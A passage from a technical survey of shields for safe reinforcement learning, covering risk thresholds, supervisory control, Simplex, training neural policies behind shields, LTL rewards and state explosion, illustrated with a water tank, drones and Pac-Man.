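An imprecise model reduces this number. If the model of the nine-level tank includes a rise of 3 that never happens, the shield leaves the agent a choice in 6 states instead of 9. The number of states is also a poor measure of how often the agent can choose, because it may spend most of its time near the edges. In the five-step run, the agent had a choice once.

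Permissiveness is harder to define when the shield allows some risk. Suppose the probability of a violation within four steps must be at most 10%, and at each step the agent can take either a harmless action or one with a 6% risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares three policies for such a case.

The shield can allow the risky action whenever the agent could still stay within the limit by being careful afterwards. Under this policy, it allows the action at every step, and an agent that takes it four times runs a total risk of about 22%. The shield can instead track the risks already taken and allow the action only once. This respects the limit, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they count a past risk even if nothing went wrong. Forbidding the risky action altogether works here, but in other models it can leave the agent with no allowed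 action. The article argues for the first policy, so the limit applies to each decision separately and does not bound the risk of the whole run.

### When the agent might still comply

For a liveness property, such as the rule that the tank's open valve must eventually close, the designer also has to decide when the shield should step in. Stepping in at any given moment may be too early, because the agent might still close the valve itself, but the rule is broken if the shield waits forever and the valve stays open.

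Sometimes a shield only needs to keep the goal possible. It can stop a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination and leave the flying to the agent. This guarantees arrival only under an assumption about the agent, for instance that it keeps trying random actions. If the tank's agent picks an action at random one time in ten, and half of those random actions close the valve, the chance that it never closes the valve in 100 opportunities is at most 0.6%. Designers usually switch off this exploration after training, so the assumption no longer holds.

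Strategy templates state the requirement without a deadline. A template attaches conditions to individual moves, such as "if the valve is open at level 3 infinitely often, it must close there infinitely often". *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (2025) extends the idea to goals such as never running out of energy. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) use templates to shield learned policies that choose actions probabilistically. Such a policy satisfies the valve condition with probability 1 if its probability of closing the valve in that state never falls below some fixed positive value.

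Another solution is to put a price on both mistakes, waiting too long and interfering too much. The designer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the shield minimizes the long-run average of

λ · (cost of interference) + (1 − λ) · (cost of bad behaviour)

The shield is a strategy in a game with costs. At each step, the learned controller proposes an action, the shield keeps or changes it, and chance determines the next state. The game treats the controller as an opponent, so the result holds for even the worst possible controller.

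Suppose a controller is stuck on green for the main road while one car per step joins the queue on a side road. Each waiting car costs 1 per step, and each intervention costs 1 and clears the queue. If the shield intervenes every n steps, the queue has (n − 1)/2 cars on average, and the total cost is

λ/n + (1 − λ)(n − 1)/2

For λ = 0.9, intervening every four steps gives the lowest overall penalty, 0.375. The designer does not have to guess a deadline directly, because it follows from the individual penalties.

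The choice of λ can also remove the guarantee. A finite model must cap the number of cars it counts. If the cap is six, a permanent queue adds a penalty of at most 6(1 − λ) per step, so with λ = 0.99 the shield minimizes its penalty by never intervening. In one simulated city, shields with λ above 0.5 never intervened. With a suitable λ, a shield of this type freed a learned traffic-light controller that had become stuck on red for the main road, using only 20 interventions.

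### Supervisory control and Simplex

Control engineers had developed similar designs earlier. In 1987 Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published a theory of supervisory control, in which a plant, such as a production line, generates a sequence of events. A supervisor observes the events and can disable controllable ones, such as the start of a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown.

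Let L be the set of finite sequences that the plant can produce, and let K be the part of L that the engineer wants to permit, where K contains every beginning of its sequences. A supervisor can restrict the plant to K exactly when no uncontrollable event leads out of it:

if s is in K, u is uncontrollable and su is in L, then su is in K

If K fails this test, it still has a largest subset that passes, because any union of passing subsets also passes. This subset corresponds to the most permissive strategy in a safety game. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* accordingly describes a shield as a supervisor that disables some of the learning agent's actions. In the tank, the valve commands are controllable, but changes in the water level are not.

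Supervisory control also has a condition for reaching goals. A supervisor is nonblocking if it always leaves the plant able to complete its task. This is weaker than a liveness guarantee, because the plant may always be able to finish but never do so.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses two complete controllers. One performs well but is too complex to verify, and the other is simple and trusted. A switch transfers control to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, which de Niza, Andersson and Moreno describe as adding small components that check whether a system's output is safe. They recommend runtime assurance for machine-learning components, whose behaviour engineers cannot determine at design time.

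An engineer who uses Simplex only has to verify one controller, not solve a game, but the agent's freedom then depends on how good that controller is. For the small tank, a suitable backup opens the valve at level 1 and, at level 3 or above, closes it as soon as the lock allows. This backup keeps the tank safe from all 17 winning states, so a switch that checks each action in advance could leave the agent as much choice as the shield does. A backup that opens the valve at level 2 instead is useless, because the environment can eventually make the tank overflow whichever of those states it starts in.

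A synthesized shield covers the whole winning region automatically. Simplex suits continuous systems, where computing that region may be infeasible but engineers already have a cautious controller they can prove safe.

### Outside the winning region

If the model is wrong or a component fails, the system may end up outside the winning region, where there may be no safe action left. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues allows any action once the environment behaves in a way the model rules out, a choice Alechina and Logan call debatable. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends defining a fallback in advance, either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the least dangerous action available.

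The solved game can help to find that action, because the backward computation marked each losing state in a numbered round, and states from later rounds are further from failure. A fallback can therefore choose the action whose worst outcome has the highest round number. In the tank with safe levels 1 to 4, where every state is losing, suppose the level is 2 and the valve is closed and free. Opening it may lead to a state from round 1, while keeping it closed leads at worst to one from round 2. Keeping it closed delays the earliest possible failure by a step, and the environment may not make the worst move in that time. If the probabilities are known, the fallback can instead choose the action with the lowest risk of failure.

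Sometimes the better fallback is to break a less important rule. Suppose the tank's safe levels are 1 to 5, and a sudden surge leaves it at level 4 with the valve locked open. If the three possible rises are equally likely, keeping the valve open overflows the tank one time in three. Closing it immediately breaks the rule against rapid switching and wears the valve a little, but brings the system back into the winning region. Solving the game cannot identify this as the better choice, because the game treats a worn valve and a flooded room as the same failure, so an engineer has to rank the rules before the system runs.

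## Training and running a neural policy behind a shield

A shield's guarantee does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, because any sequence of allowed actions keeps the tank in the winning region. The agent may be a trained network, one with random weights, or a program written to make the tank overflow. The network may also change between steps, so the guarantee holds from the first step of training, provided that the model of the tank is right.

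The guarantee leaves open whether an agent can still learn its task when something else keeps overruling it.

### Which convergence results survive

Some learning algorithms provably find the best policy. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table that estimates, for every state and action, the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. In a finite MDP, these estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

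Alshiekh and colleagues showed that such results carry over, because an MDP with a fixed shield is again an MDP. Each state of the new MDP combines a state of the environment with a state of the shield's memory. A pre-shield removes the blocked actions and leaves everything else unchanged. If a post-shield replaces the proposal a in state s by σ(s, a), the new transition probabilities are

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, σ(s, a))

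Any algorithm that converges on all finite MDPs also converges on the shielded MDP, and it finds the best policy that the shield allows. A shield computed by solving a safety game allows every policy that is safe in the model, so the agent loses no return that it could have earned safely.

The argument requires the agent to observe the shield's memory. If the tank's agent could not observe whether the valve is locked, the command to close it would sometimes work and sometimes fail in states that looked the same to the agent. For rules about single states, such as the limits on the level, the shield usually needs no memory, and the agent can learn as if there were no shield.

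The shield must also choose replacement actions by the same rule throughout training. The rule can be random, as long as its probabilities stay fixed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) mentions the option of substituting the safe action with the agent's highest current value estimate. These estimates change during training, so the same proposal in the same state can have different effects at different times. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent submit a ranking of several actions. The whole ranking counts as the agent's action, and the shield executes the first safe entry.

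*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also suggests tightening or relaxing a shield's risk threshold as the agent improves. Each change creates a new MDP, so the convergence argument applies only after the last change. The same is true of shields that repair their own specification.

The convergence proof for Q-learning matters less for neural networks, because it relies on a table in which each entry changes independently. A network uses the same weights for all states, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and the estimates may oscillate or grow without limit even without a shield. The product construction shows that a shielded deep-learning agent still has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but whether training succeeds is an empirical question.

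### Masks, credit and penalties

Action masking is the usual way to connect a pre-shield to a network. A policy network computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. The mask sets the scores of blocked actions to minus infinity before this conversion, which makes their probabilities zero. If the network would choose three actions with probabilities 70%, 20% and 10%, and the shield blocks the first, the probabilities of the other two become 67% and 33%.

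Masked versions exist for deep Q-learning and for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In deep Q-learning, the mask must also apply when the algorithm estimates the value of the next state. That estimate uses the best action available there, so including a blocked action could make the estimate too high.

With a post-shield, someone has to decide which action gets the credit for a reward. Suppose the tank is at level 4 with the valve open and free. The agent proposes to keep it open, the shield closes it, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for low energy use. The algorithm can record this in three ways:

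| Recorded for closing | Recorded for keeping it open | What the agent learns about keeping it open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | a penalty | it is a bad choice |
| 1 | 1 | it is as good as closing |

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the action the shield executed. This suits Q-learning, which can learn from actions the agent did not choose. PPO assumes that its own policy chose the recorded actions with known probabilities, which is false when the shield replaces an action. With PPO, an engineer can instead record only the proposed action and treat the shield as part of the environment, as in the formula for P′. Pranger and Könighofer warn that corrections by a post-shield may bias learning. A mask avoids this problem because the agent itself samples from the allowed actions.

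Penalties for blocked proposals can reduce performance. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15 × 9 grid while another robot circled the centre. Only the shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties settled on the best route. If the penalties count towards the return, an agent may also avoid a good route because it often proposes blocked actions along it.

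### Taking the shield away, or adding it later

Penalties for blocked proposals do not make it safe to remove the shield after training, and without penalties the agent has even less reason to avoid unsafe actions. If it received full credit for its blocked proposals, it has learned to treat them as harmless. An agent trained with a mask has had no feedback on blocked actions, so its scores for them depend on how the network generalizes from other states. If keeping the valve open at level 3 saved energy, the network may also give a high score to keeping it open at level 5.

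An engineer can add a post-shield to a finished policy without retraining it or giving it any information about the shield. The shielded policy is as safe as one trained with the shield, but it may perform badly because it never learned to work with the shield's corrections.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how much a shield can interfere with a learned policy. One agent, trained without regard for safety, had learned to cross a corridor of slippery cells beside a pit and fell in with probability 12.5%. A shield that ruled out every risk reduced this probability to zero but accepted only 2% of the agent's choices. In a power-management task, the same kind of shield accepted 77%.

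### Shielded and unshielded agents compared

Alshiekh and colleagues ran the first experiments, on small simulated tasks:

| Task | Learning algorithm | Time to compute the shield | Effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot on a 9 × 9 grid with bombs | Q-learning | 2 s | no violations, faster learning |
| robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-learning | 0.6 s | no violations, best route found with three ranked actions |
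| car driving around a block | deep Q-network | 2 s | no crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest | deep Q-network | – | no violations, same performance |
| 100-litre water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | under 1 s | same quality of policy, reached sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing when the experiment ended. In Seaquest, the agent received only screen images, while the shield read the depth and oxygen supply directly from the simulator. The Seaquest test shows that a shield can work with a network that processes images, but it doesn't show whether the shield could use images as its own input.

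*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025) reports a test with two drones. The agent controls one and has to deliver a package on a grid. The other drone might fly anywhere, so the shield treats it as an opponent trying to cause a collision. The agents trained with masked PPO at its default settings for about 120,000 steps. They received a reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for collisions and a small penalty for each step. Over five runs, the shielded agents never collided and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agents. The unshielded agents eventually learned to avoid the other drone and earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

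In a similar test by Pranger and Könighofer, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably, but the unshielded agent never learned to evade the adversary and its reward stayed low. In their other test, the agent walked beside lava on tiles where it slipped north or south with probability 0.1. Unshielded agents learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Agents with shields that allowed actions with a risk of up to 1% or 0.1% earned high rewards early on and fell only a few times. These results are also averages over five runs.

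The shielded agents learned faster partly because the shield is built from a model of the environment, which the unshielded agents lack. In the drone test, avoiding the other drone is the hard part of the task, and the shield does it for the agent. The comparisons show that such a model is valuable, but not that shielding is the best way to use it. An agent that used the same model to plan ahead might also learn quickly. Shields can also slow learning, because visiting unsafe states sometimes helps an agent understand its task.

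### Allowing a small risk

The lava example needs a shield that tolerates some risk. Such a shield has to compute how dangerous each action is. Let mₕ(s) be the lowest probability of a failure within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s. If s is a failed state, mₕ(s) = 1 for every h. For all other states m₀(s) = 0, and the remaining values follow from

rₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · mₕ₋₁(s′)

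mₕ(s) = the smallest rₕ(s, a) among the available actions a

The sum runs over all next states s′. The number rₕ(s, a) is the risk of taking action a now and then acting as safely as possible. Dynamic programming computes all values for one step, then for two steps, and so on, in time linear in the size of the model and in h. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold ε.

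The horizon h is finite because if every step carries even a tiny unavoidable risk, a failure will eventually happen with probability 1, and an unlimited horizon would make every action look equally bad. An engineer can set h to the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

For the small tank, suppose that the three possible rises are equally likely and that a closed valve lets the level fall by 1 half of the time. The valve is closed and free at level 2, and the agent wants to open it. The level moves to 2, 3 or 4 with the valve locked open. Levels 2 and 3 are in the winning region, so their lowest risk is 0. At level 4 the next rise overflows the tank with probability 1/3. The risk of opening the valve is therefore

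1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9

or about 11%. Other actions that the worst-case shield blocks have these risks:

| Valve | Level | Blocked action | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| open, free | 2 | close | 25% |
| closed, free | 3 | open | 33% |
| open, free | 4 | stay open | 33% |
| closed, free | 1 | stay closed | 50% |
| closed, free | 4 | open | 67% |

With ε = 12%, the agent has a choice of actions in one more state. With h = 1, the shield would not detect the danger of opening the valve at level 2, because doing so cannot cause an overflow within one step.

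A probabilistic shield can allow an action that leads to a state with no allowed action, which can't happen in a solved safety game. In the example, the shield allows the valve to open at level 2, but the tank may then reach level 4 with the valve locked open. The only action available there has a risk of 33%, which is above the threshold. When every available action is above the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's software allows the least risky ones.

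*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested three thresholds with the wind-blown delivery drone described earlier. The horizon was 20 steps, and training lasted about 400,000 steps.

| Shield | Route after training | Learning and reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | shortest, through the narrowest gap | slower and lower than with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | between the buildings, at a slightly greater distance | fastest and highest |
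| ε = 0 | all the way around the building | lower final reward |

Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. Permitting a small risk improved the reward because the agent could still take the useful route between the buildings but not the worst routes.

Nils Jansen and colleagues introduced a relative threshold in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). As Heck and colleagues describe it, the shield compares an action's risk with the lowest risk available in the same state. With δ = 0.5, for example, it allows actions that are at most twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so at least one action is always available. But wherever a risk-free action exists, the threshold is zero, so the shield blocks every risky action whatever the value of δ. This is true throughout the small tank's winning region. It was also true in all of Heck and colleagues'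 test problems, so they also tested a version that adds a fixed margin to the lowest risk.

### Why a threshold per decision is not enough

A threshold on each decision does not limit the total risk, as the earlier example of an agent that takes a 6% risk four times showed. Over longer runs the total can become much larger. If an agent takes 20 independent risks of 5%, the probability of at least one failure is

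1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the tank's agent opens the valve at level 2 ten times, at a risk of 1/9 each time, the total risk is about 69%. Relative thresholds also let risk accumulate. Heck and colleagues give an example with one unavoidable risk of 10% and two optional risks of 10% each. Under a 20% limit on total risk, the agent may take either optional risk, for a total of 19%, but not both, which would bring the total to 27.1%. A shield with a relative threshold of δ = 0.5 allows both.

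A simple remedy is to divide the risk limit equally among the decisions. If each of 20 decisions may add at most 0.25%, the total risk cannot exceed 5%. However, this also blocks a policy that takes a single 5% risk and is careful the rest of the time.

Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which every shield either lets some unsafe policy through or interferes with some safe one. For example, suppose a robot enters the left or the right room with probability 1/2 each. In either room it can take a safe action or a reckless one that is certain to cause a failure, and the total probability of failure may be at most 50%. A policy that is reckless in only one room meets the limit, but one that is reckless in both always fails. When the robot is in one room, the shield has no information about what it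 would have done in the other. To accept both of the policies that are reckless in only one room, the shield must allow the reckless action in each room, so it also accepts the policy that always fails.

Worst-case shields do not have this difficulty because "never fail" is a condition on each run separately, and the shield observes the run. A limit on the probability of failure is a condition on all the runs that a policy could produce, only one of which the shield observes.

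### Shields that limit the total risk

A shield can make an assumption about the missing information. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as careful as possible everywhere else. It accepts every safe policy, but in the two-room example it also accepts the robot that always fails. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other room. It guarantees that the limit holds, but it forbids recklessness in both rooms, and in their experiments it was about as strict as a shield that allows no risk.

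A better compromise is to decide in advance where the agent may take risks. The shield can allow the reckless action only in the left room, only in the right room, or half the time in each. Each of these shields guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, and none can allow anything more without breaking that guarantee. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated.

Their algorithm works towards a saturated shield by learning which risks the agent tries to take. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. For each choice the agent has tried, it computes what the total risk would be if the shield allowed that choice too, and adds the choice if the total stays within the limit. It can learn from a log of earlier runs or update the shield between episodes. Updating during an episode is unsafe because the algorithm would allow recklessness in whichever room the robot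 entered, left or right, and the robot would fail every time.

The following results are for agents that had learned to maximize reward without regard for safety. Each cell gives the probability of failure and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield accepted.

| Task | Limit | No shield | No risk allowed | Fixed margin per decision | Updated between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
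| corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 10% (20%) |
| power management | 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 4.7% (84%) |
| small drone grid | 20% | 24% | 0% (21%) | 24% (100%) | 16% (54%) |
| large drone grid | 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 19.7% (73%) |

The fixed margin often either had no effect or was as strict as the shield that allowed no risk. On the large drone grid it worked better than the shield with a guarantee, but its construction did not ensure this. The guaranteed shields need a memory of what has happened so far, and versions without it were often much stricter.

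In another solution, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the shield keeps a violation budget, which starts at the permitted total risk. With each action, the agent must also assign a budget to every state that might come next. Each budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, may not exceed the current budget. The robot with a budget of 50% can assign 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, because the average is 50%, but it can't assign 100% to both.

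They proved that, under mild assumptions, this shield admits all safe policies and no others. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the robot has to commit itself before it enters a room, so the shield has information about what the robot may do in the room it does not enter. The learning problem is harder, though, because the agent has to choose budgets as well as actions.

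### When the probabilities are uncertain

Unlike a worst-case shield, a probabilistic shield depends on estimates of how likely each outcome is, and small errors in those estimates add up. If an action's true risk is 8% but the model's estimate is 5%, the chance of at least one failure in 20 uses is 81% instead of the predicted 64%.

When a range is known for each probability, the shield can use the worst value in it. The calculation is the same as before, except that an adversary picks the transition probabilities from the permitted ranges after the agent picks an action. Suppose the tank's level rises by 2 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Opening the valve at level 2 then carries a risk between 9% and 25%. A shield with a 12% threshold has to use the upper figure and block the action, even though the best estimate of the risk might be below 12%.

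Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, extended this kind of calculation from safety to all properties that a parity condition can express, which include everything in LTL. Their algorithm computes the highest probability with which the agent can guarantee satisfying the property under the worst permitted transition probabilities. They also proved that, once the automaton for the property is part of the state, both the agent and the adversary have optimal strategies that need no further memory or randomness. The algorithm can provide a benchmark for a learned agent, but it does not yet provide a shield because it returns one best policy instead of a set of allowed actions.

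### Turning the formula into a reward

The other way to combine LTL with learning is to turn the formula into a reward, which requires no shield or model. A program translates the formula into an automaton, runs it alongside the environment, and rewards the agent when the automaton makes progress. For "always eventually p", the program could reward the agent whenever p holds. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then try to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula.

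It is hard to choose rewards that have exactly this effect. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Sadigh and colleagues. In 2019 Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to that paper's translation from formulas to rewards and proposed a corrected one that uses a different type of automaton. Even the later methods have parameters, and the best policy for the reward is guaranteed to be the best for the formula only in a limit that the parameters never reach.

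Discounting shows why. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal eventually and receives a reward of 1 when it arrives. A slow route always succeeds but takes 200 steps. A fast one takes 10 steps and succeeds half of the time, and otherwise the agent is stuck for ever. The formula "eventually goal" favours the slow route, but the expected return depends on the discount factor γ:

| γ | Slow route | Fast route |
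|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

With γ = 0.999 the agent makes the right choice here. But for every γ below 1, a long enough route makes the agent wrongly prefer the gamble, and someone who does not know the environment can't tell which γ is close enough to 1.

### What an agent cannot learn from finite data

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no choice of reward or algorithm can remove this difficulty completely. They used the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) criterion, in which the user chooses a tolerance and a confidence level, such as 0.1 and 95%. The algorithm must return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is, with at least the chosen confidence, within the tolerance of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend only on the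 tolerance, the confidence level, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions.

An algorithm can meet this criterion for an LTL formula only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether any given run satisfies the formula. "The tank fills to level 5 within 30 steps" meets this condition, but formulas that use "eventually" or "always" in general do not.

The proof uses pairs of environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. An agent starts in a state with two buttons. One button leads to the goal with a small probability p, and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent can press again. The best policy is to keep pressing the goal button, which eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, while the other button never does. The agent does not know which button is which, and if p is one in a billion, a million presses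 have only about a 0.1% chance of showing it. Otherwise the agent has to guess, and it is wrong half of the time. No fixed number of samples is enough for every such pair, because p can always be made smaller.

With a deadline of 30 steps, the same ignorance does little harm because neither button is likely to do anything in that time. Even a policy that guesses wrong does almost as well as the best one.

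The theorem also applies to safety properties, since the same buttons pose the same problem when the rule is "never enter the trap". An agent without prior knowledge therefore cannot guarantee that it has learned a nearly optimal policy for a safety rule with no time limit. A shield avoids the problem because it starts with a model. If an engineer knows which button can lead to the trap, the shield can block that button without knowing p or taking any samples.

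Yang and colleagues sort the ways around their result into four groups:

- An engineer can restrict the formula to a fixed number of steps.
- An algorithm can report how good its policy is known to be, although in the worst case it can report only that the probability of success lies between 0 and 1.
- An engineer can supply knowledge about the environment. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, about 3,000 presses reveal the right button with 95% confidence.
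- Researchers can replace LTL with a similar objective that is easier to learn, for instance a discounted version.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* addresses the last of these with general conditions under which an objective is learnable. Roughly, a long enough initial part of a run must determine the run's value to any desired precision, and a program must be able to compute that value. Discounted reward meets these conditions. For example, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 1,000 steps changes the return by less than 0.005. "Eventually goal" does not qualify, because a run that has not reached the goal after a billion steps may still reach it later.

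An engineer can combine a shield for the safety rules with a reward for the goals. The shield's guarantee holds as far as the model is correct, while progress towards the goals depends on how well the agent learns. Deadlines make the goals easier to learn only if success or failure is decided within a fixed number of steps. "Deliver this parcel within 30 steps" is decided after 30 steps, but "deliver every parcel within 30 steps of its arrival" is a safety property with no last step, so the impossibility theorem applies again. A shield can enforce this property if timely delivery is always possible in the model.

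## State explosion: how far the computation scales

An engineer has to compute a shield before an agent can train with it. For the small tank this takes a fraction of a second, because the game has only 20 states. For larger problems the computation may never finish, because the model of the environment grows exponentially with the number of components. The deterministic automaton built from a full LTL specification can also be doubly exponential in the size of the specification.

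### Where the states come from

Two tanks have 20 × 20 = 400 states, because each state of the first can occur together with each state of the second. The possible outcomes of actions multiply too, from 75 for one tank to 75 × 75 = 5,625 for two. The attractor computation handles each outcome once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of outcomes. The last column of the table assumes a computer that handles a billion outcomes per second.

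| Tanks | States | Outcomes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 75 | under a microsecond |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 2.4 billion | 2.4 seconds |
| 7 | 1.3 billion | 13 trillion | 3.7 hours |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ | 178 years |

Researchers call this growth state explosion.

A short specification can also require a controller with a very large number of states, because of what the controller has to remember. Suppose the environment sends a list of code words of n bits each, then a marker, then one more word, and the controller must output whether that last word was on the list. The LTL formula stays short because it only has to express that some earlier word matches the last one in every bit. But the controller has to remember which of the 2ⁿ possible words have occurred, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of words. It needs a different state for each set, because if two sets led to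 the same state, it would give the same answer for a word that is in only one of them. With 3-bit words the controller needs 256 states, with 5-bit words 4.3 billion, and with 10-bit words about 10³⁰⁸.

The general translation from LTL has two steps, each of which can cause exponential growth:

1. The tool builds a nondeterministic automaton, whose states record which parts of the formula still have to come true. A formula of length n can require about 2ⁿ states. In the example, this automaton guesses which word on the list will match the last one.
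2. A controller cannot act on a guess about the future, so the tool makes the automaton deterministic. The new automaton keeps track of all the guesses that are still possible, and 2ⁿ states have 2^(2ⁿ) subsets.

Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. It can be solved in doubly exponential time, and it is at least as hard as every other problem that can. Some of those problems provably need doubly exponential time, so LTL synthesis does too in the worst case. The hardness proof uses a short formula that requires the controller to write out a computation with 2ⁿ memory cells. The environment picks one cell, using n bits to name it, and the formula checks only that cell. The choice is not revealed to the controller in advance, so the controller has to write every cell correctly.

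Faster algorithms for parity games don't prevent either kind of growth, because they only reduce the time needed to solve a game of a given size, and the explosion happens while a tool is building that game. Even the linear algorithm for safety games would take 178 years for ten tanks. A computer 75 times as fast could handle only one more tank in the same time.

There is also no general way to avoid listing the states. Solving even a safety game is EXPTIME-complete when the input is a short description of the variables and rules, so some games need exponential time whatever the method. The remedies below therefore all depend on some structure in the problem.

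### What synthesis tools can solve

Practical problems are often much easier than the worst case. Since 2014, researchers have used SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for synthesis tools, to measure how much easier. The competition ranks tools by the number of problems they solve and the size of the circuits they produce (*The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, 2024).

In the 2025 competition, ltlsynt solved 1,297 of 1,586 LTL specifications and SemML solved 1,295. Strix, which had won the LTL tracks every year from 2018, stopped taking part in 2023. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, compared all three tools with a new version of SemML on 1,585 of the competition's specifications, with a limit of 30 minutes each:

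| Tool | Decided whether a controller exists | Also produced a circuit if one exists |
|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,213 |

All four tools solved 924 of the specifications in under 10 seconds, and none solved another 128. The choice of tool makes a difference for only a few hundred of them, so it matters less than how difficult the specification is.

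SemML builds the automaton one state at a time and repeatedly checks whether the part built so far is enough to decide the game. If the controller can win without leaving that part, the remaining states need not be built. Each state is labeled with LTL formulas that describe what still has to happen. A machine-learning model uses these labels to estimate which moves are likely to win, and SemML explores those first. A bad estimate wastes time but cannot produce a wrong controller, because the game solver still has to prove that the strategy wins. Křetínský and colleagues trained the model only on artificial formulas, so its training data did not include the competition's specifications. They attribute the 51 additional decisions over version 1.0 to better guidance and faster software.

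*Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports better results from general-purpose language models. The model receives the specification and writes a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. If its answer is that no controller exists, it writes a winning strategy for the environment instead. A model checker, a program that examines every possible execution, then proves the answer correct or returns a counterexample, in which case the language model tries again. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of corrections. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 1,193 at first and 1,355 after corrections. The specifications are public, so the models may have seen some in training. But with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 123, so memorized solutions can't explain most of its success.

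One advantage of this method is that a circuit can be far smaller than its list of states. In one of the specifications, 27 clients report when they finish a task, and the controller must send a signal once all of them have reported since the last signal. It must remember which clients have reported, which gives about 134 million possible states. A circuit stores this record in 27 bits, and the Verilog program has about twenty lines. *Natural Synthesis* also collected 57 specifications with an adjustable size, such as the number of clients, and set each size to the largest value used in the competition. The best conventional tools solved 19 of them, and the language models solved about 38.

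In the worst case, a controller grows exponentially even when it is written as a circuit. The controller for the code words, for example, needs 2ⁿ bits of memory. The model checker can also run out of time on a correct design.

These results are also limited as evidence about shields, because a competition entry has to find only one controller that works, while a shield needs all the safe actions in each state. An engineer could still use a single synthesized controller as the trusted backup in a Simplex architecture, but the agent would have only as much freedom as that backup allows.

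### Billions of states

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says current shields can handle "billions of states", citing *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). An earlier version of that paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), details the model used for the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A full model of the classic maze has about 10⁵⁰ states. The shield's model has about 10¹² because it leaves out the rewards and the dots, each of which would double the number of states without affecting whether a ghost catches Pac-Man.

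A trillion states were still too many to process together, so Jansen and colleagues made four further simplifications:

- The shield looks only 10 steps ahead.
- A separate small computation determines the risk in each situation where Pac-Man has to choose a direction.
- Each computation ignores ghosts that are too far away to reach Pac-Man within those 10 steps.
- The program computes the risk from each ghost separately and then combines the results.

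The individual computations involved models with about a million states. The ghosts' behaviour came from observations in smaller mazes, so the risks are estimates.

| Maze | Ghosts | Computations | Total time | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 10 min | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 18 min | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 1 h 1 min | 1% | 7% |
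| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 5 h 32 min | 0% | 0% |

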